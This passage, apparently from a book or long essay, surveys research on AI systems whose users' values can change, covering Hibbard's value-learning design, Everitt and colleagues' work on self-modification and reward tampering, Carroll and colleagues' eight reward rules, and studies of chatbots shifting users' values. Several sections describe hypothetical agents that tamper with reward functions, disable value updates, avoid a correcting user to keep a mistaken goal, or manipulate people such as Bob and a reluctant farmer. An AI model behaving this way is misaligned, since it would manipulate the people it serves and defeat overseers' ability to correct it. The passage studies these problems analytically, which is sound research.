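3. For each predicted future, the second agent runs two copies of the model, one set in the present and one in that future. It connects them so that the modelled present person can look and listen around the future for a short time, choosing where to go.
4. The modelled person gives the future a score from 0 to 1. The same model may give different answers on different runs, so the agent averages them by how likely each is.
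5. The agent averages the scores of all the people, with extra weight on raising low scores, and takes the action with the best expected total over time.

Hibbard proves that the first agent will report its model accurately. The agent is judged only on how well the model explains a record that is already complete, and nothing it reports can change that record. The design still requires a great deal of surveillance, which Hibbard calls very intrusive. He suggests that people might agree to let an AI model them in return for having their values counted.

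In step 4, the agent could take the person's values from either of two times. Hibbard considers this rule first and rejects it:

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′))

He adopts this one instead:

u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′))

Here d is a person, z′ is a predicted future, and z_m is the present, when the second agent starts work. What d lives through in the predicted future is h_d(z′). The utility function u_d scores how good each outcome is by d's values, and the bracket right after u_d shows which time those values are taken from. Under the adopted rule, the agent scores d's future life by d's present values, rather than by the values d would have in that future, as the rejected rule does.

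If Ana were the only person who counted, and the AI could either treat her or leave her alone, her scores on Hibbard's scale would be as follows:

| Rule | Leave her alone | Treat her | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected: future Ana scores the future | 0.6 | 0.9 | Treats her |
| Adopted: present Ana scores the future | 0.6 | 0.2 | Leaves her alone |

A stronger drug might raise the 0.9 to 1, but it would not affect the 0.2. The adopted rule therefore avoids the trouble that Pettigrew's weighted average has with powerful drugs, because it gives the later self's scores no weight. It also doesn't need a common scale for Ana's two selves. It still needs one for different people, and Hibbard admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding their scores. He limits everyone's scores to the range from 0 to 1, which he compares to giving each person one vote.

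### Who counts, and for how long

Besides changing people to get better scores from them, an AI could create new people who are easy to please. Suppose ten people give their future an average of 0.6, and the AI adds ninety who would give any future a 1. The average rises to 0.96, though nobody's life has improved. Hibbard prevents this by counting only the people who exist when the second agent starts work.

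He wants both the list and the values to be updated over time. As people become richer, healthier and better educated, their values will change. He thinks they would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems kept running the world to serve their old values, and asks whether anyone today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore thinks the AI should relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. The people already on the list would decide by consensus which new beings to add.

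An AI that updates its list of people could raise their average score by letting those with low scores die. If two people score their lives at 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, and dropping the second person from the list after their death would raise it to 0.9. Hibbard keeps the dead on the list with a score of 0, so this death would lower the average to 0.45.

### An agent's own goals

An AI agent could also wirehead itself by rewriting its own goal, and the remedy looks much like Hibbard's. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. Whether it does so depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and whether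 it foresees that a new utility function would change its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Assumes its later actions will follow | Effect on self-modification | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | Encourages it | It ends up caring only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | None either way | It damages itself by accident |
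| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Discourages it | It resists correction |

The hedonistic agent types the command because doing so gives it a score of 1 at every step, which no other plan can beat. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it assumes it will keep playing good chess whatever it does to itself. The realistic agent predicts that typing the command would make it stop trying to win. It judges that future by its current goal of winning, so it leaves the goal unchanged. Hibbard draws a man with a syringe who reasons the same way. He knows that as an addict he would neglect his health, family, friends and work, and he refuses the drug because he cares about them now.

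Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will be just as good by that function. The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows which of its actions would modify it. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on what modifications it has made. The result covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess player might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. The result also doesn't protect against a bad original goal, since a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct it.

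Suppose an AI's goal is to make Ana's rating of her own life as high as possible whenever she gives one. A realistic agent would keep that goal and still treat her, because the treatment changes Ana and not the goal. To protect her present values, the designers have to write them into the goal, as Hibbard does. They also need something like the realistic agent to stop the AI from replacing that goal with an easier one, and either safeguard can fail while the other works.

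### Planning by the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar safeguard for agents that learn from rewards. A reward function scores each step of such an agent's behaviour, and an agent that can alter the function may find this easier than doing its task. The safeguard, current-reward-function optimisation, replaces the first of these totals with the second:

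Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Sₜ is the state of the world at a future time t, and R is the reward for that state. Θₜ is the reward function at time t, and Θₖ is the reward function now, at time k, when the agent chooses a plan. The agent simulates the outcomes of each plan and scores them all with the current function, Θₖ. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) lists a 2012 paper by Hibbard as one example of this design.

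In their main example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds, but by mistake the reward function starts out rewarding rocks. It gets corrected if the agent passes the user's square, and the agent can also flip the settings itself by standing on certain squares. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best plan would be for three kinds of agent:

- An ordinary agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, and collects both.
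- An agent that scores the future by its current function, and takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that scores the future by its current function, but plans as if that function would also guide all its later actions, neither avoids the user nor touches the settings. It ends up collecting diamonds, as the user intended.

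The agent that avoids the user is a realistic agent, and it protects its mistaken goal, which matches the prediction in the 2016 table. The agent that accepts correction resembles the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

They prove that the agent that foresees its later behaviour has no reason to affect its reward function except to preserve it, and that the agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no reason to affect it at all. Both results assume that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, and that the reward for a state depends only on that state, not on which reward function is in force by then. The first result also assumes that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next.

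These assumptions are reasonable for a setting in a robot's memory, but they fail if the reward function stands for a person's values. Ana's values affect the world directly, because she writes quartets out of love for music. Her present score for a treated year also depends on what she would care about during that year. So the proofs don't rule out that an AI scoring the future by her present values would have a reason to keep her devoted to music, since she would then write more of the quartets she now wants to exist.

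### Seeing a life from outside

Hibbard concedes that people judge a future less accurately by touring it than by living in it. He relies on them to recognise a catastrophe when they see one, and argues that the AI would not cause human extinction because every sane person gives it close to the lowest score. Finer comparisons are harder. Suppose an AI has to choose between a colostomy, which patients in the early survey rated at 0.92 and other people at 0.80, and another treatment whose results both groups would rate at 0.85. If the AI used a healthy person's present values, it would reject the colostomy, though the person might have come to prefer it. Adaptation may inflate the patients' rating, but the AI would ignore that rating whether or not it was inflated.

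The diner who has never tried a cuisine has the same problem, since his model would walk past the restaurant. Paul would say that no tour could show people what life is like after a more drastic change. Hibbard could have the modelled person live in the future for several years before scoring it. But the modelled Ana would need the treatment to live the treated life, and her score would then come from her later values, as under the rule Hibbard rejected.

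A tour may also mislead people about what the future contains. Velleman's objection to Brandt applies here too, since a short visit to the treated Ana might show only the cheerful dinner or only the covered piano. Hibbard reduces this risk by letting the modelled person steer. But the agent still supplies the pictures and sounds, and the result depends on whether it has modelled both Ana and the future correctly.

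### The trouble with updating

Hibbard's periodic updates can conflict with the values the AI is using when an update is due. Suppose Ana's interest in music will fade by itself, and in five years she will want to garden. Her present self scores a year of gardening at 0.4 and a year in which the AI coaxes her back to the piano at 0.5, even allowing for her reluctance. If the AI updates, it will help her garden, which scores 0.4 a year by its current values. If it disables the update, it can coax her back to the piano and get 0.5. The AI therefore does better by its current values if nobody corrects it, like the agent that avoided the user and kept collecting rocks.

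At first Hibbard made updating part of the AI's definition, so the AI would update without checking whether doing so served its current goal. He later realized this was not enough, because an AI might still act to remove that part of its definition.

Updating also means that the AI can end up acting on value changes it caused. The adopted rule gives the AI no credit for Ana's later approval, but five years of its help might change her anyway, for instance by leaving her with less need to see other musicians. If the help moved her values as far as five of the clinic's ten doses would, she would score an untreated year at 0.45 and a treated year at 0.55. At the next update, the AI would adopt those scores as her present values, which would give it a reason to finish the treatment.

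Hibbard's later design tries to solve both problems. The agent looks back over its past actions and learns to predict how much value each kind produces. It scores the results of each action by the values people held just before it. Since those values move along as people change, the agent learns updating as part of what it is trying to do and has less reason to prevent it. To remove the incentive to make people easier to please, Hibbard adds a filter based on this difference:

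δ = V(after) − V(before)

V(before) is a weighted average of the scores for everything that has happened since the action, judged by the values people held just before it. V(after) is the same average, judged by the values they hold at some later time. Both use the same events and the same model of the world, so a positive δ means that people's standards have changed in the action's favour. The strictest version of the filter requires that δ never rise above zero. A milder version requires only that the average δ not rise above zero, and another gives more weight to later increases. An action that fails the filter gets a value of 0.

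The filter would catch Ana's treatment, since 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. It would also catch the diner's first evening at the new restaurant if he had expected a 0.3 and found it a 0.8, and Ruth's education if she came to value it more highly than she did before university. Hibbard expects AI to give people better education and hopes that their values will develop as a result, but his filter can't distinguish that development from the effect of a drug. A drug that made people dissatisfied with everything would pass. The filter also doesn't compare people's scores with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, so if people tend to grow more contented with age, their rising scores would count against whatever the AI had done beforehand.

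Everitt and colleagues discuss a method that does use a baseline, in which the agent optimises its estimate of what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. For Ana, it would use the values she would have had without five years of the AI's help, under which an untreated year is still worth 0.6 and a treated one 0.2. The agent then has no reason to make her values easier to satisfy. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. If the AI had helped Ruth get to university, it might go on treating her as the believer she would have been at home. This is one of several possible standards, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) found faults in all eight it compared.

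### Changes that earn no reward themselves

Even if none of these problems arose, an AI that gained nothing from people's later approval might still change them as a side effect, which Everitt and colleagues leave for future work. Suppose a student wants quick answers, and an AI supplies them so well that he gradually loses his curiosity. Under the adopted rule, this loss counts against the plan if he now cares about staying curious and the AI foresees the loss, but it may not count at all if he has never thought about his curiosity.

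An AI may also change people as a means to something else. Suppose it serves a town of 100 people, who all give the town as it is a score of 0.5. A new road would raise the score to 0.6 for 99 of them, but it has to cross the land of a farmer who refuses to sell and who would score the result at 0.1. Leaving out Hibbard's extra weight for low scores, the road would raise the average from 0.5 to 0.595. The AI could get it built by manipulating the farmer until he was glad to sell. His later gladness would not raise the average, because the AI would still use the score he gives now. But even if he gave a score of 0 to a future in which the AI manipulated him, the average would be 0.594, which is still higher than 0.5.

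Hibbard argues that his agent would avoid anything a large majority of people abhor. The farmer's neighbours might abhor the manipulation if they saw it, but on a short tour of the future they might see only the road. Designers could separately ban manipulation, but they would then need a way to tell it from ordinary persuasion, which was already difficult in the case of Omar and his chatbot.

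## What does an AI do to people whose values it can change?

Hibbard's AI scores the future by people's present values, but a designer could choose other rules. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and four colleagues compare eight of them in a single mathematical model.

The AI in this model acts in steps. At step t the world is in a state sₜ, the person has values θₜ, and the AI takes an action aₜ. What happens next depends on a probability:

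T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the chance that the world will next be in state sₜ₊₁ and the person will have values θₜ₊₁. The action can therefore change both the world and the person. Each set of values the person might have has its own reward function, R. Ordinary models have only one reward function, so the best plan is the one with the highest expected total reward. Here the same step can get a different score under each reward function, and someone has to decide which scores the AI should add up.

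### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him go back to normal. His scores depend on which of the two he is at the time:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he normally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

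Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, using the values he has at that step. He scores the first dose of conspiracy theories at -100 and each later dose at 100. Over two steps, influencing him totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 for influencing him and 30 for leaving him alone, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. For any period longer than two steps, the AI will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

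A defender of this rule could say that if the scores are right, Bob is better off. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes that welfare adds up over time and that both versions of Bob score on the same scale, and philosophers dispute these assumptions. The defender might add that if Bob minded enough, he would have given the first dose a lower score. He would have to score it below −800 to block the influence over ten steps. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his scores from 100 to 200 so that the rule favored the influence again, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting his scores.

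### Lock-in and the would-be poet

An AI that used Bob's initial values throughout would leave him alone. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when it started, it would keep him one. If he returned to normal by chance, it would turn him back into one, even though by then he would object.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting "value lock-in", a term other writers use for whole societies stuck with one set of values. Lock-in can also happen in ordinary products. If a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may go on encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because the chatbot may have kept him from changing.

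An AI that ignores a person's later values can still have a reason to change them. One example is Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If it did, he would become a poet, hate it, and score every step of his new life at −10. An AI serving his initial values would push him into poetry anyway and keep him there, even if the score were −1,000, because it never counts that score. Hibbard's AI might do this too, if Derek toured his future and still thought the poems were worth the misery.

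An AI that locks in people's present values and one that changes them can behave in much the same way. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player and a robot make soup together. The player comes to enjoy whichever job they do, but at first they care only about delivering plates. A robot that acts on this initial preference will stop them from ever carrying an onion, in case they start to like it. A robot that tries to maximize the sum of the player's enjoyment at each moment will block the plates until the player carries onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, which gives someone who loves carrying onions more to enjoy.

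### Eight rules

In the table below, R(θ, t) is the score of step t under values θ. The person's values are θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end, after H steps. Unless the table says otherwise, the AI picks the plan with the highest expected total score.

| Rule | What the AI aims for | Idea | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | Each moment should suit whoever is living it | It rewards making people easy to satisfy |
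| Final | Σₜ R(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | Later approval should earn the AI nothing | It causes lock-in, and can leave people miserable |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) × R(θ, t) | Use the values people would have developed on their own | It can't help people improve on those values, and it would still push Derek into poetry |
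| Constrained real-time | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), using only plans that leave the development of values unchanged | Rule out influence altogether | It often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | R(θₜ, t) for the current step only | An AI that ignores the future can't profit from changing it | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI plans badly |
| Privileged | Σₜ R(θ*, t) | One set of values, θ*, is the right one | Someone has to choose θ*, and the AI may still lead people away from it |
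| ParetoUD | A plan that every set of values scores at least as high as doing nothing | Influence people only if none of their possible selves would object | Doing nothing may be the only such plan |

Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more, is an example of the privileged rule. The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguously desirable". If several plans qualify, the AI must choose one that can't be made better according to some values without becoming worse according to others.

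Several of these rules roughly match existing methods. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are close to the real-time rule, because people click on what they want at that moment. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of answers they have just read. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final rule, since a model can raise its rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction may soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than continuing to nag her. If it does, she ends up eating burgers without guilt and is truly satisfied.

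### What each rule does with Ana

Suppose an AI can treat Ana at the start of a ten-year period, and that the treatment is permanent. She scores the first year by her present values, because she still has them when it begins. The totals are:

| Rule | Treat her | Leave her alone | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 | 60 | Treats her |
| Final | 90 | 60 | Treats her |
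| Initial | 20 | 60 | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | 20 | 60 | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Not allowed | 60 | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic (first year only) | 2 | 6 | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged, using present values | 20 | 60 | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged, using later values | 90 | 30 | Treats her |
| ParetoUD | 20 by present values, 90 by later values | 60 by present values, 30 by later values | Leaves her alone |

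The final rule favors treating her even if only one year counts, by 9 to 6. Under the real-time rule, treatment scores 2 + 9(H − 1) over H years and refusal scores 6H. Refusal scores higher over two years, by 12 to 11, but treatment scores higher over three, by 20 to 18, and its lead grows by three points every year after that.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about the real-time rule. It covers simple cases in which the person has two possible sets of values, the AI can switch them from one to the other but not back, and chance plays no part. If the average score per step can be higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, the AI will make the switch when it plans over a long enough period, however low the initial scores are. If Ana found the idea of treatment repugnant enough to score the first year at −100, the AI would still treat her if it was planning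 for 37 years or more.

Limiting how far ahead an AI system plans removes some kinds of bad influence and encourages others. A system that plans only a few steps ahead can't influence people slowly, and it has less time to make up for any reward it gives up at first to do so. This seems to be a reason to build such systems. But some influence benefits a system immediately. Clickbait gets more clicks today and makes readers distrust the site later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

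Most of the rules leave Ana untreated, but this supports her refusal less than it seems to, because the initial, natural-shifts and myopic rules protect whatever values the AI finds when it starts. If the AI first met her after the clinic had treated her, her contented values would be the initial ones, and all three rules would keep her treated, which would score 9 a year rather than 3.

ParetoUD doesn't depend on when the AI arrives. It wouldn't let the AI treat Ana or reverse her treatment, because each change would be worse than doing nothing by one of her two sets of values. But it could allow a drug that relieved her worry and left her love of music intact, since that might be better than doing nothing by both sets.

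The rule's weakness is that it forbids any action that would be bad by even one set of values the AI could produce. If the AI could also make Ana treasure her worry, the rule would forbid giving her the drug that relieves it, even if nobody meant to give her those values. An AI that could change people in more ways might therefore be allowed to do less for them. Kanwal and Tran expect that following the rule would mean doing nothing in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues reply that if nothing an AI can do is clearly good for its users, its designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build it.

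### What would have happened anyway

Natural shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD all compare the AI's plans with the no-action baseline. Carroll and colleagues also use this baseline to define influence. An AI influences someone's values if those values develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing, whether or not the AI benefits from the change. The definition therefore covers side effects, such as the student's loss of curiosity.

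It is often unclear what doing nothing would mean, since a news site, for example, has to show its readers something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, but admit this is somewhat arbitrary. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the pupil with one taught by a human tutor.

The baseline can also be bad. Without help, the builder who became addicted to painkillers after his back operation will probably stay addicted. The natural-shifts rule would then score his future by an addict's values, and constrained real-time would forbid the AI to cure him, because a cure would change what he wants. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, discrimination and violence. But designers who choose which baselines are good enough are deciding which values people ought to have.

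### The same numbers for a depressed patient

Leo has been depressed for years and refuses a treatment that would probably cure him. He believes that his bleak view of life is honest and that happy people are fooling themselves. He now scores a depressed year at 6 and a cured year at 2. Once cured, he would score a depressed year at 3 and a cured year at 9.

Leo's numbers are the same as Ana's, so all eight rules give the same results for both. Yet many people who would want the AI to leave Ana alone would hope that Leo gets treated.

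Carroll and colleagues make this point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has some energy, she is glad of the nudge and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. The paper gives Diana the same scores as Bob, so anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone needs a rule that depends on more than the scores and how actions change them.

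One reply is that Leo shouldn't be treated against his will either. Someone can think a cure would be good for him and still think nobody may impose it. An AI that left both Leo and Ana alone would then be acting rightly. But this doesn't explain why the treatment seems good for Leo and bad for Ana, and it is a weaker reply in Diana's case, since the AI would only be nagging her.

Another reply is that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the cases. Leo may have wanted different things before he became ill, and the cure would probably restore his ability to enjoy them, whereas Ana's treatment would take away an ability she has. Designers could add such facts, though Carroll and colleagues think it would be very hard to add all the ones that matter. The designers would also have to decide what the facts imply. If they gave priority to a person's earliest values, the AI would help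 Leo, but it would also try to return Ruth to the faith she lost at university. To treat Leo and Ruth differently, the designers would need a view about which changes of values are legitimate, which the scores don't provide.

### Limiting how far an AI may change someone

Since AI systems will influence people anyway, Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how much. At each time t, they measure how far the person's values are from where the baseline would have put them:

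Δ(t) = d(average θₜ with the AI, average θₜ under the baseline)

Here d is some measure of distance between sets of values, and the averages are over the ways things might turn out. The AI must then meet two conditions:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is a budget for influence over the whole period, and δ is a cap on influence at any one time. Suppose the clinic's full treatment moves Ana's values by 10 units, 1 for each of the ten doses. A single dose whose effect lasted ten years would use 10 units of the budget, and the full treatment would use the same amount if the clinic completely reversed it after a year. The budget therefore accounts for both the size of a change and how long it lasts, which seems sensible.

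The cap works less well. Kanwal and Tran mean it to limit how fast values change, but it limits only how far values are from the baseline. With a cap of 5, an AI could give Ana five doses overnight. To limit speed, the designers would have to cap how much that distance grows at each step. Because the formula compares averages, an AI could also toss a coin to decide whether to make Ana much more devoted to music or much less. If her average devotion stayed the same, the measured influence would be zero.

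Even if these faults were fixed, a limit would restrict good and bad changes of the same size equally. After her fifth dose, Ana would want the rest of the treatment, but the limit would hold her to a compromise that neither her present nor her later values favour. Kanwal and Tran offer their proposal as a sketch. They leave the measure of distance, the budget and the cap for others to choose, and report no experiments.

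### How long do the changes last?

An AI that holds people to their past values could do lasting harm if the world changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Conditions keep changing, and people do better when their values fit the current conditions. People gradually adapt, but each assistant pulls its user toward its estimate of what the user has valued in the past.

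The stronger this pull, the worse the users did, and the longer they took to recover from a sudden change in conditions. After a very large change, users with weak assistants recovered quickly, while those with strong assistants stayed badly adapted. They also kept using their assistants, because people in this model lose trust in an assistant only when it disagrees with them, and here the two still agreed because both were out of date.

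For a single user in steadily changing conditions, Tomašev and colleagues derive how many steps the user's values stay behind:

(α + λ) / (λ × w)

The strength of the assistant's pull is α, the speed at which it updates its picture of the user is λ, and the speed at which the user adapts to conditions is w. With their standard value of 0.05 for w, the formula gives:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Speed of updating (λ) | Steps behind |
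|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

In this version of the model, the assistant delays change without stopping it, and faster updating offsets much of the effect of a stronger pull. That supports Hibbard's wish to keep relearning people's values. But the simulation assumes, without testing, that real assistants pull people toward their past. It also assumes that people are better off when they fit in. If conditions were changing because the clinic had persuaded everyone that ambition was a disease, the same pull might protect Ana. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting some social changes may be morally necessary.

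All these rules also assume that someone can measure a person's values accurately. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because people often changed their answers when a case was repeated. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the trend was weak. For the 153 people who were least consistent on both measures, AI models trained on their own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 most consistent people. For the least consistent group, errors also generally increased as more time passed after training.

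The study was too short to show whether any of these changes lasted. But it suggests that if an AI measured someone's initial values on a single day and then served them for years, it would be acting partly on passing moods and lapses of attention.

An experiment found that talking with commercial chatbots changed people's values, but only briefly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. Some participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed text that the researchers had put together from the same three models' output. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything,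 and didn't mention any values.

Compared with people who had only read the text, those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, such as their own success, and less to their relations with others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. People's opinions of their chatbot didn't predict how far their values had moved, so they may not notice such an effect or guard against it.

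Other conversations with AI have had longer effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot that was trying to change people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Tomašev and colleagues cite another, in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Both experiments used deliberate persuasion and measured judgements or beliefs, which may change more easily than a person's deepest values. None of these studies followed anyone who talked to a chatbot every evening for a year, as Omar did, so nobody knows whether many small shifts would fade or add up.

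Even a brief shift in values matters if someone makes a decision before it fades. It also matters for training, because when a developer asks people to rate a conversation as it ends, they may judge it by values that the conversation has just changed and that they will no longer hold an hour later.
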